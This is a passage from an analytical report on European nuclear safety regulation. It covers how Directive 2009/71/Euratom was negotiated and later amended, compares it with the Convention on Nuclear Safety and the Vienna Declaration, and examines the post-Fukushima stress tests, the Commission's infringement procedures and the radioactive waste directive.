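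These terms clearly suited the regulators, because the law would oblige governments to give them money, staff and legal powers but leave their decisions alone. Their self-interest does not discredit the principles, since a regulator without money or authority is dangerous. But it helps to explain how a group so divided in 2007 could formally adopt the ten principles in October 2008, by which time the principles were meant to guide the drafting of a directive.

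Six weeks later the Commission presented a new draft. Its impact assessment had compared four options: doing nothing, setting common safety standards for existing plants, enacting only a framework of accepted principles, or enacting that framework and also calling on states to develop further requirements for new reactors. The Commission chose the last option and described the approach as a "complete reversal" of its first draft, because the new proposal built on the national regulators' powers.

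According to the impact assessment, some governments had by then openly dropped their opposition and the nuclear industry had become a firm supporter. Several countries were planning to build new reactors or extend the lives of old ones, and investors wanted legal certainty. The European Parliament had only a consultative role, as its *Report on the proposal for a Council directive (Euratom)* (2009) records. The Council adopted the directive unanimously on 25 June 2009.

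The 2003 proposal would have been enforceable in the same court, so enforcement alone cannot explain why governments blocked it and then accepted its successor. The two texts differed most in their level of detail and in how much discretion they left to national governments. But the lighter duties may not be the only reason governments accepted the second text. By 2009 the enlargement was over, the industry had changed its mind, and the regulators had spent years in consultations.

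### What ministers took out and put in

Ministers softened even the second proposal. Article 6 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive (Euratom)* (2008) would have required member states to "respect" the IAEA's fundamental safety principles and observe the obligations of the CNS. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), the version ministers adopted, mentions the IAEA principles only in its preamble, as a framework to which states should have regard.

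The IAEA nevertheless announced in 2009 that the directive gave "binding legal force" to its Fundamental Safety Principles. That description fits the draft directive better than the final version, which binds states to some of the same ideas, such as the operator's prime responsibility for safety, but not to the IAEA document as a whole.

Other changes gave governments more room. The draft required the regulator itself to grant licences and gave it the power to withdraw them, while the final text requires only that each country's system provide for licensing and revocation. The final text also dropped the call for further requirements for new reactors. The draft subjected the regulator and the national regulatory system to outside review, but the final text requires review only of "relevant segments", which the state chooses.

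Ministers also added an explicit requirement that operators assess and continuously improve the safety of their installations. They added another that states share the results of any peer review with one another and with the Commission.

### The convention and the directive compared

The table sets the duties of the CNS beside those of the directive as ministers adopted it in 2009.

| Subject | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Directive 2009/71/Euratom | Difference |
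|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Land-based civil power plants, with fuel and waste facilities on the same site | Also research reactors and plants for enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and spent fuel storage | Strengthened |
| National framework | Safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement | The same four elements, plus a duty to improve the framework in the light of experience and research | Mostly copied; content of the safety rules left open |
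| Regulator | Authority, competence, money and staff; "effective separation" from promoters of nuclear energy | Powers, money and staff; functional separation to ensure "effective independence"; a list of necessary powers | Copied, then made more specific |
| Operator | Prime responsibility for safety; safety assessments throughout a plant's life | Prime responsibility, which nobody can delegate; regular assessment and continuous improvement as far as reasonably achievable | Strengthened; technical criteria left open |
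| Siting, design and emergency plans | Articles 16 to 19 | No corresponding articles | Left out |
| Reporting | To the other parties before each review meeting | To the Commission by July 2014, then every three years; the Commission reports to the Council and Parliament | New recipients, similar timetable |
| Peer review | Of each national report, in the country groups | Self-assessment at least every ten years, followed by an international peer review of parts that the state selects | Compulsory in place of voluntary IAEA missions; response to findings left open |
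| Enforcement | Consultation between the parties | Action in the Court of Justice by the Commission or another member state | New |

The 2009 directive's largest omission is the lack of articles on siting, design and construction, which the convention has, though they are loosely worded. The directive requires operators to verify that they have measures, including physical barriers, to prevent accidents and limit their consequences, but it sets no standard for those barriers. These omissions are largely in the areas where the Court had found the weakest powers and where regulators least wanted European rules. The directive had no objective for the design and operation of plants until it was amended in 2014.

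The directive requires each country to have national safety requirements and someone to enforce them, but leaves the form and content of those requirements open. Under Article 4, each government decides how to adopt them and through which instrument. For example, a country can put a rule on flood protection into an act of parliament, a ministerial decree or a licence, and the directive does not prescribe a height for the flood wall.

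Peer review at the CNS meetings is based on written reports, while the directive refers to IRRS missions, which visit the country. Until 2009 governments could choose whether to invite a mission. The directive obliges them to invite one at least every ten years, but not to follow its advice. The directive's preamble describes the process as "advice by peers rather than control or judgement", not as an inspection or audit.

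### One duty followed through: an independent regulator

The rules on the regulator's independence show most clearly how the wording became stricter, because the same idea appears in the convention, in both versions of the directive and in every national system. Article 8 of the CNS requires "effective separation", a term so broad that a ministry could claim to comply by putting its regulators and its energy planners in separate departments under the same minister.

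In 2008 the Commission proposed requiring the regulator to be free from "any influence that may affect the safety". Ministers preferred a narrower requirement. Article 5 of the 2009 directive requires the regulator to be functionally separate from any body concerned with the promotion or use of nuclear energy, including electricity production, to ensure effective independence from undue influence. The reference to electricity matters where the state owns the power company, since a ministry that manages the state's shares would presumably count as such a body. Because the directive refers only to "undue" influence, a government may still legitimately influence its regulator in some ways, for instance when it sets the budget.

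Stanič reads "effective independence" as independence in practice as well as in law, but thinks it unlikely that anyone would interpret the term differently from the convention's "effective separation". She may well be right about the words, but the important difference is who interprets them. Under the convention each government in effect judges its own arrangements, whereas under the directive the Court of Justice can overrule it.

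A court needs something definite to apply, however, and the 2009 text offered little. The 2014 amendment, which appears in the consolidated version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), sets out what independence requires. National law must now ensure that the regulator:

- is functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and neither seeks nor takes instructions from them;
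- bases its decisions on robust and transparent safety requirements;
- has a dedicated and appropriate budget, which it manages itself;
- employs enough qualified staff;
- has procedures to prevent and resolve conflicts of interest;
- can publish safety information without clearance from another body, subject to interests such as security.

Some of these points are easy to check in the documents, such as whether the regulator has its own budget line and whether a rule requires a minister to approve its press releases. Whether its budget is "appropriate" and whether it has "enough" staff remain matters of judgment.

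The amendment also loosened one requirement. In 2009 ministers required that the regulator itself be able to take enforcement action, including suspending a plant's operation. Since 2014 the regulator has only needed the power to "propose or carry out" such action, so the decision can be left to someone else.

National systems still differ widely. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022), which relies mainly on governments' own reports, distinguishes three models. In one, used by many countries including France, Spain, Sweden, Romania and the Czech Republic, the regulator is outside all the ministries. It usually has its own legal personality and answers directly to the government or prime minister. This separation goes further than the directive, which requires the regulator to be separate only from bodies with a stake in nuclear energy.

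Many others have an independent authority supervised by a ministry with no such stake, such as a ministry for the environment, health or the interior. The ministry may only check that certain decisions are lawful, or it may supervise the regulator's activities more broadly. All but a few governments told the Commission little about the scope of this supervision. In a few countries, the regulator is a department of a ministry that neither promotes nor uses nuclear energy.

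A regulator inside the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power, as in Japan before 2011, fits none of these models and would breach the duty. Otherwise, a regulator's independence from ministers can vary widely. In a few countries the government still grants the licences itself, after the regulator has assessed the plant.

A regulator's independence also depends on its funding and staffing. A legally separate authority can still rely on a finance ministry for every post. The Commission found that no member state reported its regulator's budget as inadequate, although several IRRS missions and some regulators' own annual reports indicated that funding needed more work. Another risk is the movement of senior staff between the industry and the regulator, and several countries require a waiting period before such a move.

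It is harder to establish how far the directive caused these arrangements. The Commission lists reorganisations in Hungary, Austria, Croatia, Portugal, Italy and the Netherlands between 2017 and 2022, and says their aims included strengthening the regulator and responding to IRRS recommendations. The timing is consistent with the 2014 amendment having had an effect. But governments reorganise agencies for many reasons, and Austria and Portugal have no nuclear power plants in operation.

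### Whether the directive changed anything

Critics of the directive could quote its preamble, which stated that the member states had already taken measures that enabled them to achieve a high level of nuclear safety. In its 2008 proposal, the Commission assured governments that they all complied with the duty to have a legislative framework and that this provision should cause them no difficulty. The ten principles practically guaranteed that the directive would demand little of states that already regulated nuclear safety, because they did not allow it to fundamentally change any state's approach.

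The Commission's Impact Assessment Board, an internal panel that checks the case for new legislation, also had doubts. In September 2008 it asked for a better explanation of what the proposal would add. It repeated the request in October, asking specifically whether the differences between national standards raised safety concerns. The Commission replied mainly by citing the possible cross-border effects of an accident, legal certainty for the public and investors, and the "widely differing" safety measures it had observed in plans for new plants. It did not identify a member state whose existing rules left a reactor unsafe.

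Stanič, who supported the directive, also thought it might in practice contribute little to safety or public confidence, because it created no European inspectors and governments were unlikely to publish their reports. She was wrong about the reports, all of which the Commission now publishes on its website. The lack of inspectors remains, and it was a political choice rather than a constitutional necessity, since Euratom has long had inspection powers in other fields. Under Article 35 of its treaty, for example, the Commission can visit and check the stations that monitor radioactivity in the air, water and soil.

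The directive did require some new law. Countries that had followed the convention's narrower scope had to extend their rules to research reactors and fuel plants, a modest change where the main installations were already regulated. Countries without a nuclear industry acquired a framework that would apply if they ever developed one.

Supporters reply that the important change was in enforceability, so the amount of new national law in 2011 is a poor measure of the directive's value. Suppose a government moves its nuclear regulator into the energy ministry to save money. Under the CNS, other countries can ask about this at the next review meeting and perhaps record a challenge in a report that the public will not see. Under the directive, the Commission can take the government to court. A provision that required no change from a country in 2011 can therefore stop it from weakening its safeguards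 in 2030. It may also give a regulator a new argument in a budget dispute.

This reply is convincing for only some of the directive's duties. A judge can easily establish whether a country has a licensing system, has given its regulator the power to suspend operation, has submitted its report or has invited a peer review. It is much harder to establish whether 40 inspectors are enough for six reactors, or whether an operator has improved safety "as far as reasonably achievable". The directive's obligations are therefore much easier to enforce when they concern institutions and procedures than when they concern the condition of a plant.

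The member states attached strong enforcement to a shallow agreement, in the terms that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties. Their theory implies that shallow agreements need enforcement least, which supports the critics. But establishing enforcement first may have been sensible, because governments could accept the court's authority while their duties were light and add demanding ones later. Whether they would was uncertain in 2009, and on this reading the directive's main value depended on later amendments.

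The 2009 directive contained no European standard for reactor safety, which limited its use in disputes like the one over the Temelín plant. Stanič suggested that such disputes could now go to the Court of Justice, and Austria could have sued if the Czech Republic had lacked an independent regulator or a proper licensing system. But Austria had raised 29 separate issues about the plant, and judges would have needed a European safety standard to decide any engineering question among them.

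## The post-Fukushima safety objective: voluntary worldwide, binding in Europe

On 11 March 2011, four months before the transposition deadline for the 2009 directive, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

After Fukushima, governments in Vienna and in Brussels considered the same idea, that engineers should design new plants, and operators should improve older ones, so that even a severe accident does not cause a large release of radioactive material, or one too early for people nearby to get away. The idea became a declaration without legal force worldwide, and binding law in Europe through an amendment to the 2009 directive.

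### Switzerland's attempt to amend the convention

Right after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal to amend Article 18 of the CNS, which covers design and construction, to include safety targets that both new and existing reactors would have to meet.

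Many governments did not object in principle to applying the amendment to new reactors. Countries with older reactors opposed it, above all the United States, which has the most nuclear power of any country. They argued that they would have to close plants because modern safety features would be too expensive to add and in some cases would not fit. Owners also could not have calculated the cost in advance, because the parties would have settled the specific requirements only after passing the amendment.

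Hibbs traces the dispute to two approaches to old reactors. European governments had for years made owners upgrade their plants continually, and the cost did not seem prohibitive in regulated, monopolistic electricity markets. American plants sold power in more competitive markets, and their regulators preferred cheaper measures that changed the design less. The regulators and the industry maintain that these measures are effective. The same treaty article would therefore probably have cost American owners more than European ones. Companies that sell reactors also lobbied their governments, because none wanted a treaty that favoured a rival's design. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside it.

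The amendment procedure was a further obstacle. It required a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three quarters of the parties, which in 2015 meant 58 of 77. A 2005 amendment to another treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, was still not in force ten years later because too few parties had ratified it.

Even a successful amendment would have divided the membership. Under Article 32 of the CNS, an amendment applies only to parties that have ratified it, so some states would have had strict duties under Article 18 while others kept the old ones. The states most likely to stay outside were those whose older reactors worried the amendment's supporters. Such a split is a drawback for a treaty that depends on countries reviewing one another by a common text, but it would not obviously have been worse to bind 58 states to a strict duty than to have no strict duty at all.

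### The Vienna Declaration

At their review meeting in April 2014, the parties debated the proposal for eight days without agreeing, and left it to a diplomatic conference on 9 February 2015. By then, opponents had practically ensured that a non-binding statement would replace it. Russia had wanted compulsory standards in 2011 but now emphasised agreement. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*, Berdennikov (2015) welcomed the parties' commitment to consensus. The IAEA announced that the conference, chaired by Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, had unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

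The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) sets out three principles. New plants should avoid early radioactive releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Operators should regularly reassess the safety of existing plants and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. National rules should take account of the IAEA safety standards.

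The parties adopted these principles "to guide them, as appropriate" in carrying out the convention, so each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration creates no new legal duty. France's nuclear regulator, which had supported the amendment, called the outcome a setback because it "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states."

The declaration still had practical advantages over an amendment. It took effect immediately and covered every party, including the United States. The parties also linked it to their binding duty to report, deciding that each national report should describe planned safety improvements at existing plants and that the 2017 review meeting should examine the technical criteria countries use to apply the principles. A government can disregard the principles without breaking the treaty, but it has to expect questions about them.

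Later meetings have not made the declaration any stricter. The parties reaffirmed their commitment to its principles in 2023. The 2026 summary report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety mentions this in a single paragraph and adds that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles. This is weak evidence of alignment, because the paragraph names no plant, upgrade or country. The parties also agreed several changes to the review process in 2026, but none would give the principles legal force. The principle on new plants has become more important, because 26 parties are building reactors or considering them, including three that are building their first.

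### The European stress tests

The EU's response began when the European Council, which brings together the heads of state and government, called for a safety review of every nuclear power plant in the EU. ENSREG, the group of national regulators, worked out a method with the Commission's support. These "stress tests" measured safety margins, meaning how far conditions could exceed the designers' assumptions before a plant lost control of its reactor. If a plant's defences were built for a five-metre flood, for example, its operator had to consider what a higher one would do.

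According to ENSREG, the tests covered earthquakes, floods and other external events that could disable several safety functions at once. They also examined situations such as the loss of outside electricity, and how staff would manage a severe accident. The European Commission counted 132 reactors operating in the EU at the time. All 14 member states with working plants took part, along with Lithuania, which was dismantling its own. Switzerland and Ukraine joined voluntarily.

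The operators first assessed their own plants and proposed improvements. National regulators then checked the assessments and wrote a report on each country by the end of 2011. In the last stage, which ended in April 2012, 70 experts reviewed the national reports. They came from the Commission and the member states, including states without nuclear power, according to a question-and-answer page published by the news site EUbusiness. Austria, which had spent years in dispute with the Czech Republic over the Temelín nuclear plant, could therefore help examine its neighbours' plants through a common procedure.

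All the countries had taken significant steps, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that ENSREG found wide variation in their approaches and in how much they had done. The European Commission found that some member states did not apply IAEA guidance on earthquakes or flooding. Studies of the likelihood of different accidents varied greatly in scope and depth, and in some countries they urgently needed to be brought up to international standards. Guidelines for handling severe accidents also needed updating. In 2008 the Commission's own reviewers had asked whether differences between national standards raised safety concerns, and these findings gave it much better evidence for answering that question.

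The tests left out security and off-site emergency response, and Greenpeace (2015) criticised both omissions. A separate group dealt with security because governments treat protection against attack as a national matter. The omission of emergency response matters for the safety objective because whether a release is "early" depends on how long the emergency services need to protect or evacuate the people living nearby.

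The 2009 directive did not require the stress tests, which were Europe's most intensive safety review since the accident. They were a peer review, and the binding rule came two years later.

### What Article 8a requires

The Council adopted the rule in July 2014 as part of Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which amended the 2009 directive. In the consolidated text from the Council of the European Union, Article 8a obliges member states to require that nuclear installations are designed, sited, built and operated with the objective of preventing accidents. If an accident happens anyway, the objective is to limit its consequences and avoid two kinds of release:

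- "early radioactive releases that would require off-site emergency measures" when there is not enough time to carry them out;
- "large radioactive releases" requiring protective measures "that could not be limited in area or time."

A fairly small release would still be early if it began before a nearby town could evacuate, and a release that made farmland unusable for decades would be large even if everyone had left in time.

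The objective applies in full only to installations that receive their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For those licensed earlier, it serves as "a reference for the timely implementation of reasonably practicable safety improvements." A plant licensed in 2013 therefore counts as existing even if it starts up ten years later. Article 8c requires a safety review of every installation at least once a decade, with the objective as the reference.

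"Reasonably practicable" generally means that an owner must make an improvement if it is technically feasible and its cost is not out of proportion to the gain in safety. A mobile diesel generator would usually pass that test, but a core catcher under a 1970s reactor might not if fitting it meant rebuilding the foundations. The directive defines eleven terms but not this one, so the regulator has to judge each case.

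The phrase lets old plants keep operating below the standard for new ones. It made the rule affordable and answered the main objection to the Swiss amendment, that treating old and new reactors alike would force closures. But it also allows two regulators to reach different conclusions about what the owners of similar reactors must do.

### Two similar texts with different legal force

The Council adopted Article 8a seven months before the Vienna conference, and the two texts closely resemble each other.

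| | Vienna Declaration, 2015 | Amended directive, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Avoid early releases and those requiring long-term protective measures | Avoid early releases and those requiring measures without limit in area or time |
| Cut-off for "new" | None | First construction licence after 14 August 2014 |
| Existing plants | "Reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, in a timely manner | "Reasonably practicable" improvements, in a timely manner |
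| Safety reviews | "Periodically and regularly" | At least every ten years |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Member states with nuclear installations, and others if they decide to develop them |
| Enforcement | None; questions at review meetings | Action in the Court of Justice |

The directive is more precise about dates and intervals, but its engineering requirements are hardly stricter. Once the drafters had added "reasonably practicable," a government could have accepted the same words as a treaty duty without committing itself to close a plant, and no court would have interpreted them. Cost therefore cannot fully explain why opponents of the Swiss amendment refused a binding global rule, and they evidently also objected to legal obligation itself.

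Europe had fewer states to persuade (28, against 77 parties in Vienna), but which states they were probably mattered more than how many. Hibbs reports that European countries overwhelmingly supported the Swiss amendment, so largely the same governments wanted a binding rule in both Vienna and Brussels. They needed the agreement of the United States only in Vienna.

Existing institutions also made agreement easier. In 2014 ministers only had to amend a directive, on a legal basis that the Court had confirmed in 2002. A qualified majority could have adopted the amendment, and it would have bound every member state, including any that were outvoted. No national parliament had to ratify it. The regulators already met through ENSREG, and the stress tests had given them a shared account of the weaknesses in their plants.

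The shared court is a less convincing explanation for the agreement. A promise is riskier to make when a court can enforce it, so the court should have made governments more reluctant to agree. But they had already accepted its role in 2009 and had to decide only on the new duties in 2014. This gives some support to establishing enforcement before adding duties.

Public alarm probably sped up Europe's amendment. Europe adopted it about three years and four months after the accident, whereas the first directive had taken over six years from proposal to adoption. But the public was alarmed outside Europe too, and that did not lead to a binding amendment in Vienna.

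A simpler explanation is that European governments agreed because many of their plants had already been improved. In the European Commission's 2022 review of the directive, countries including Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden reported many safety improvements that predated the stricter wording. If this explanation is right, the directive mainly confirmed what member states were already doing, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a treaty that states readily accept.

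One comparison cannot separate these causes, because Europe differed from the rest of the world in all of them at once. The two negotiations also influenced each other, since European governments took part in both and may have had less reason to hold out for a binding rule in Vienna once they had one at home. The comparison does show that the wording was not too strict to become law, since 28 governments made it law. It gives much less reason to expect that a court and a small membership would have the same effect among countries that had not already been upgrading their plants.

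### How far the upgrades have gone

After the stress tests, each participating country wrote a national action plan, most by the end of 2012. Experts reviewed the plans at a workshop in Brussels in April 2013. Each regulator answered questions there from its counterparts and the public, according to *ENSREG and the European Commission adopt the NPP stress tests follow-up report* from ASN, then France's nuclear regulator. Countries had to update their plans by the end of 2014, and a second peer review followed in 2015.

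After that, progress became uneven. Greenpeace (2021) found that some countries had published several updates since 2015 and others none. ENSREG lists a final report from France in December 2020 and one from Finland in March 2021. The Czech Republic issued its final report in October 2023, after three further updates, and Bulgaria's regulator, BNRA, published its own the same month. The plans in these four countries therefore took eight to eleven years to reach a final report. Some of that time was probably unavoidable, because operators had to design the equipment, obtain approval and install it while a reactor was shut down.

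According to the European Commission's 2022 review, operators' typical upgrades include mobile diesel generators, extra water supplies to cool the core, and instruments that still work in a severe accident. They also include recombiners, which remove hydrogen before it can explode, and filtered vents, which relieve pressure in the containment building while trapping much of the radioactive material.

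The same review found that some operators had installed recombiners or filtered vents only recently, while others with similar reactors, such as those in Sweden, had done so decades earlier. This is a long delay for equipment that directly serves the objective of Article 8a, and the article's vague wording makes the delay hard to challenge. None of the reporting countries explained how it decides which improvements are reasonably practicable, and some said comprehensive criteria were impossible to write. The Commission warned that countries might therefore respond differently to similar safety problems.

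Europe has no common numerical limit for either kind of release, although Finland and Sweden have set limits for a large release and Hungary has set them for both kinds. A court would therefore find it very hard to rule that a particular reactor needed a filtered vent by a particular year.

Some of the work is unfinished fifteen years after the accident. According to the European Commission's nuclear safety page in spring 2026, ENSREG was still following countries with open actions, but the page did not name them. ENSREG published summaries of progress on the plans in 2019, 2021 and 2024 and intends to publish no more, although it will keep reporting on individual countries until they close their plans. The amended directive requires no general progress reports after the one that accompanied the Commission's 2022 review. Finding out which upgrades are still missing will therefore mean checking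 country by country.

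## What happens when a member state does not comply

The European Commission can take a government to court for breaching a nuclear directive, but only after several earlier steps, and the court can normally impose a fine only if the government then fails to comply with its judgment. This power used to rest on Articles 141 to 143 of the Euratom Treaty. In December 2009 the Lisbon Treaty replaced them with the EU's general rules, Articles 258 to 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so a case about reactor safety now follows the same procedure as one about drinking water.

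### From the first letter to a fine

The Commission tries to settle problems before it starts the formal procedure. Article 33 of the Euratom Treaty requires governments to send it their draft laws on radiation protection, so it can object before a parliament votes. Once a law is in force, the Commission can raise doubts about it through EU Pilot, an informal channel for questioning national governments. If the answers do not satisfy the Commission, it can begin the formal steps below.

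1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, which sets out the suspected breach. The government normally has two months to reply.
2. If the reply is inadequate, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which states its legal case and sets a final deadline, usually another two months.
3. The Commission refers the case to the Court of Justice.
4. The Court decides whether the state has breached its duty. The state must comply with the judgment, but normally pays no fine at this stage.
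5. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can send a new letter and then return to the Court, which can impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both.

The Court imposes these fines under Article 260(2), as it did in *Commission v Slovakia* (2018), a case about landfill sites. Under Article 260(3), it can fine a state sooner, in its first judgment, for failing to notify the national law that implements a directive, but only if the directive was adopted under a "legislative procedure". The Council adopts Euratom directives as non-legislative acts, so Article 260(3) apparently does not apply to them.

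The procedure can take years despite its two-month deadlines, because the Commission can wait as long as it likes between steps. Italy, Austria and Croatia had to submit national programmes for managing radioactive waste by 23 August 2015, but sent only drafts. According to NucNet's *EC refers Austria Croatia and Italy to court over nuclear waste notification* (2018), the Commission sent letters of formal notice in April 2016 and reasoned opinions in July 2017, and announced in May 2018 that it was referring the three countries to the Court. The Court ruled against Italy in Case C-434/18 on 11 July 2019, almost four years after the deadline (Court of Justice of the EU, *Sentenza della Corte di Giustizia dell'Unione Europea*, 2019, printed by the Italian Senate).

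A fine takes much longer. Italy's towns were supposed to have proper waste-water systems by the end of 2000, but the Court first ruled against Italy in 2012 and fined it in 2018. Changeur's *Italy to pay EUR25 million fine and EUR30 million penalty* reported that the number of places without proof of a compliant system fell from 109 to 74 between the two judgments. In another case about household waste in Campania, the second judgment came five years after the first. The Court then ordered Italy to pay €20 million, plus €120,000 for each further day of delay, according to EUWID's *Campania waste crisis*. At that pace, a government that missed a nuclear deadline could expect a fine about nine or ten years later.

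Most governments comply before they are fined, and the procedure gives them several chances to do so. But a minister who is unlikely to be in office in ten years has little personal reason to fear a fine.

### Missing law, incorrect law and law that nobody applies

How quickly the Commission acts depends largely on what the government has done wrong. Failure to notify any national law is the easiest breach to detect, because the Commission only has to check which countries have written to it by the deadline. It does not have to read legislation or inspect any sites, and the government can hardly dispute the facts. In March 2025, for example, the Commission sent letters to nine states over a ban on subsidies for fossil-fuel boilers that had applied only since January (European Commission, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, 2025).

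Incorrect transposition takes more work to find. Officials first check whether a country has notified a provision for every article of the directive (a completeness check), and then whether those provisions achieve what the directive requires (a conformity check). They have to read the laws of 27 countries in more than 20 languages, and the relevant provisions are often spread over several statutes and decrees. Belgium's drinking-water law was due in January 2023, but the Commission did not send a letter about errors in it until December 2025, according to the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2025).

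Non-compliance is hardest to detect when a country has good law but does not apply it. Ireland changed its rules on environmental assessment after losing a case in 1999, but the European Commission's *June infringements package* says that Ireland did not enforce the new rules for peat cutting. The Commission opened a new case in 2019. Peat cutting can at least be seen from outside, but the Commission has no reactor safety inspectors. If a nuclear regulator never uses its power to order repairs, the Commission may learn of this only from the regulator's own reports, a peer review or a complaint.

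Enforcement does not match risk. The Commission will almost certainly open a case against a country that sends in its law six months late, even if that country's reactors are very safe. It may never find out that a country which sent in a perfect law on time has a regulator too weak to apply it.

### The record on reactor safety and radiation protection

All member states reported that they had adopted laws to implement the original 2009 directive, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2015). The Commission nevertheless found that some regulators needed more staff or money, and that some national reports did not make clear which public body issued licences or imposed penalties. Reports from several countries hardly mentioned nuclear installations other than power plants. The Commission also had to remind some governments to send in the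 results of their peer reviews, as the directive required.

The Commission responded to most of these problems with recommendations and promised to pay "special attention" to them when it checked the 2014 amendment. That was reasonable for gaps in a report, but a shortage of staff at a regulator is more serious because, in the Commission's own view, it could endanger the regulator's independence.

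Member states had to put the amendment into national law by 15 August 2017. Belgium had not notified the European Commission of any measures by then, and the Commission sent it a first letter in December. Belgium reported some measures in February 2018, but the Commission considered them incomplete and issued a reasoned opinion in June, when it also sent first letters to Poland and Spain, according to its *June infringements package* (2018).

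The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Implementation of the obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022) and *Progress of implementation of Council Directive 2011/70/EURATOM* (2024). It also covers the 2013 directive that sets basic safety standards for protecting workers, patients and the public from radiation.

| What states had to do | Due | Failure | Cases | Still open |
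|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose the amended Nuclear Safety Directive | August 2017 | Missing or incomplete law | At least 7 | None in 2022 |
| | | Possibly incorrect law | 26 EU Pilot inquiries | Assessments finished by 2022 |
| Transpose the radiation protection directive | February 2018 | Missing or incomplete law | 26 | 6 in 2022 |
| | | Incorrect law | 2 | 2 in 2022 |
| Transpose the waste directive | August 2013 | Incorrect law | 15 | 6 in 2022, 2 in 2024 |
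| Submit a national waste programme | August 2015 | No final programme | 3 referred to the Court | All programmes in place by 2024 |
| | | Inadequate programme | 21 | 18 in 2022, 18 in 2024 |

The Commission reported no referrals to the Court and no fines over the amended Nuclear Safety Directive. Within five years of the deadline, every government had answered the Commission about missing law, and most doubts about the content of national laws had been settled through technical discussions and EU Pilot. Supporters of the directive can reasonably count this as a success, since the aim is to correct national law, not to collect fines. But the Commission does not usually publish its EU Pilot questions or governments' replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether governments corrected serious faults or persuaded officials that there were none.

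Late or incomplete transposition was more common for the radiation protection directive, over which the Commission opened 26 cases. It took Italy to the Court in July 2019, as Agence Europe's *Italy before Court for failure to transpose EU rules* (2019) reported. The number of cases was high partly because there was a lot to transpose. The directive replaced five earlier ones and covers hospitals and factories as well as power stations.

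The Commission has made much slower progress on cases about the content of waste programmes. All 18 cases open in 2022 were still open two years later. A government can resolve a case about missing legislation by passing it, but to fix an inadequate programme it may have to decide where to bury its waste and who will pay.

### What the auditors examined

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, has no power to judge a state's compliance with a directive, but it examined the Commission's part in the system in Special Report 03/2020. The Court's *Commission met its nuclear safety responsibilities under Euratom Treaty* (2020) gives the overall verdict that the Commission had "generally met its responsibilities on nuclear safety".

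The auditors examined the Commission's checks on national implementation of the directives on nuclear safety, radiation protection and waste. They found that many states had notified the Commission of their measures for the first two by the deadline. This is compatible with the 26 cases over radiation protection, because a government can send in several laws on time and still leave out some of what the directive requires. Implementation of the waste directive had gone worse, and most of the Commission's 15 cases over incorrect transposition were still open.

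On this subject, the European Court of Auditors mainly criticised the Commission's method, and recommended a new approach to monitoring the transposition of future directives. The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on European Court of Auditors' Special Report 03/2020* (2020) adds that this might also let the Commission help states adopt the right measures. Chayes and Chayes favoured such help over punishment. The Council only "noted" the recommendation. On a separate one, about the Commission's opinions on nuclear investment projects, it also recalled the member states' own powers over nuclear safety.

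The audit did not cover the technical side of nuclear safety or how states apply the international rules. Its favourable verdict therefore shows that the Commission did its own job reasonably well, but it is little evidence of whether the directives made any plant safer. The auditors could not easily have covered more, because they were auditing the Commission, which does not supervise safety at the plants.

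### Radioactive waste: from a second convention to a second directive

Radioactive waste is a fuller test of enforcement because the Commission has used more of the procedure and progress is easier to observe. Observers can check whether a country has a place to dispose of its most dangerous waste.

The legal sequence for waste was the same as for reactors. In 1997, three years after the CNS, governments adopted the Joint Convention, a treaty on managing spent fuel and radioactive waste safely. Like the CNS, it relies on national reports and peer review, and has no court or sanctions. Euratom later joined it, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Commission's 2003 proposal on waste failed, but the Council adopted Directive 2011/70/Euratom on 19 July 2011.

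The directive goes further than the convention mainly by requiring each state to have a national policy and a written programme for carrying it out. The programme must cover all types of spent fuel and radioactive waste from generation to disposal, with a timetable, a cost estimate and indicators for measuring progress. States must report to the Commission every three years and invite an international peer review at least every ten years. The directive sets no common date for opening a repository, so a court has no such deadline to enforce. A common date would have been difficult to set because geology, the amount of waste and public attitudes differ greatly between countries.

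Most governments fell short in some way. In May 2018 the Commission sent letters to nine states over errors in their national laws and to 16 over their programmes, with some receiving both, according to Agence Europe's *Twenty member states challenged on transposition and/or implementation of nuclear waste directive* (2018). Three weeks later it wrote to six states about errors in their laws, as the European Commission's *June infringements package* (2018) shows. In total, 22 of the 28 member states received letters, almost five years after the transposition deadline.

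The pressure probably helped to get national programmes written, although nobody can say how many would have appeared anyway. By 2024 all 27 member states had one, including Italy and two other states that had missed the deadline by almost three years and that the Commission had referred to the Court. National law also improved, and the Commission closed most of its cases on incorrect transposition after governments changed their legislation. It credited its discussions with governments, their self-assessments and the peer reviews.

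The programmes are often weak. The Commission found that only a third contained concrete plans from generation to disposal. More than a third had lacked proper progress indicators in 2019, and little had changed since. Delays of up to five years were common, and governments that updated a programme mostly postponed its milestones. Several national reports were almost identical to the ones submitted three years before. The Commission concluded that the directive had "not to date fully achieved" its objectives for all categories of waste.

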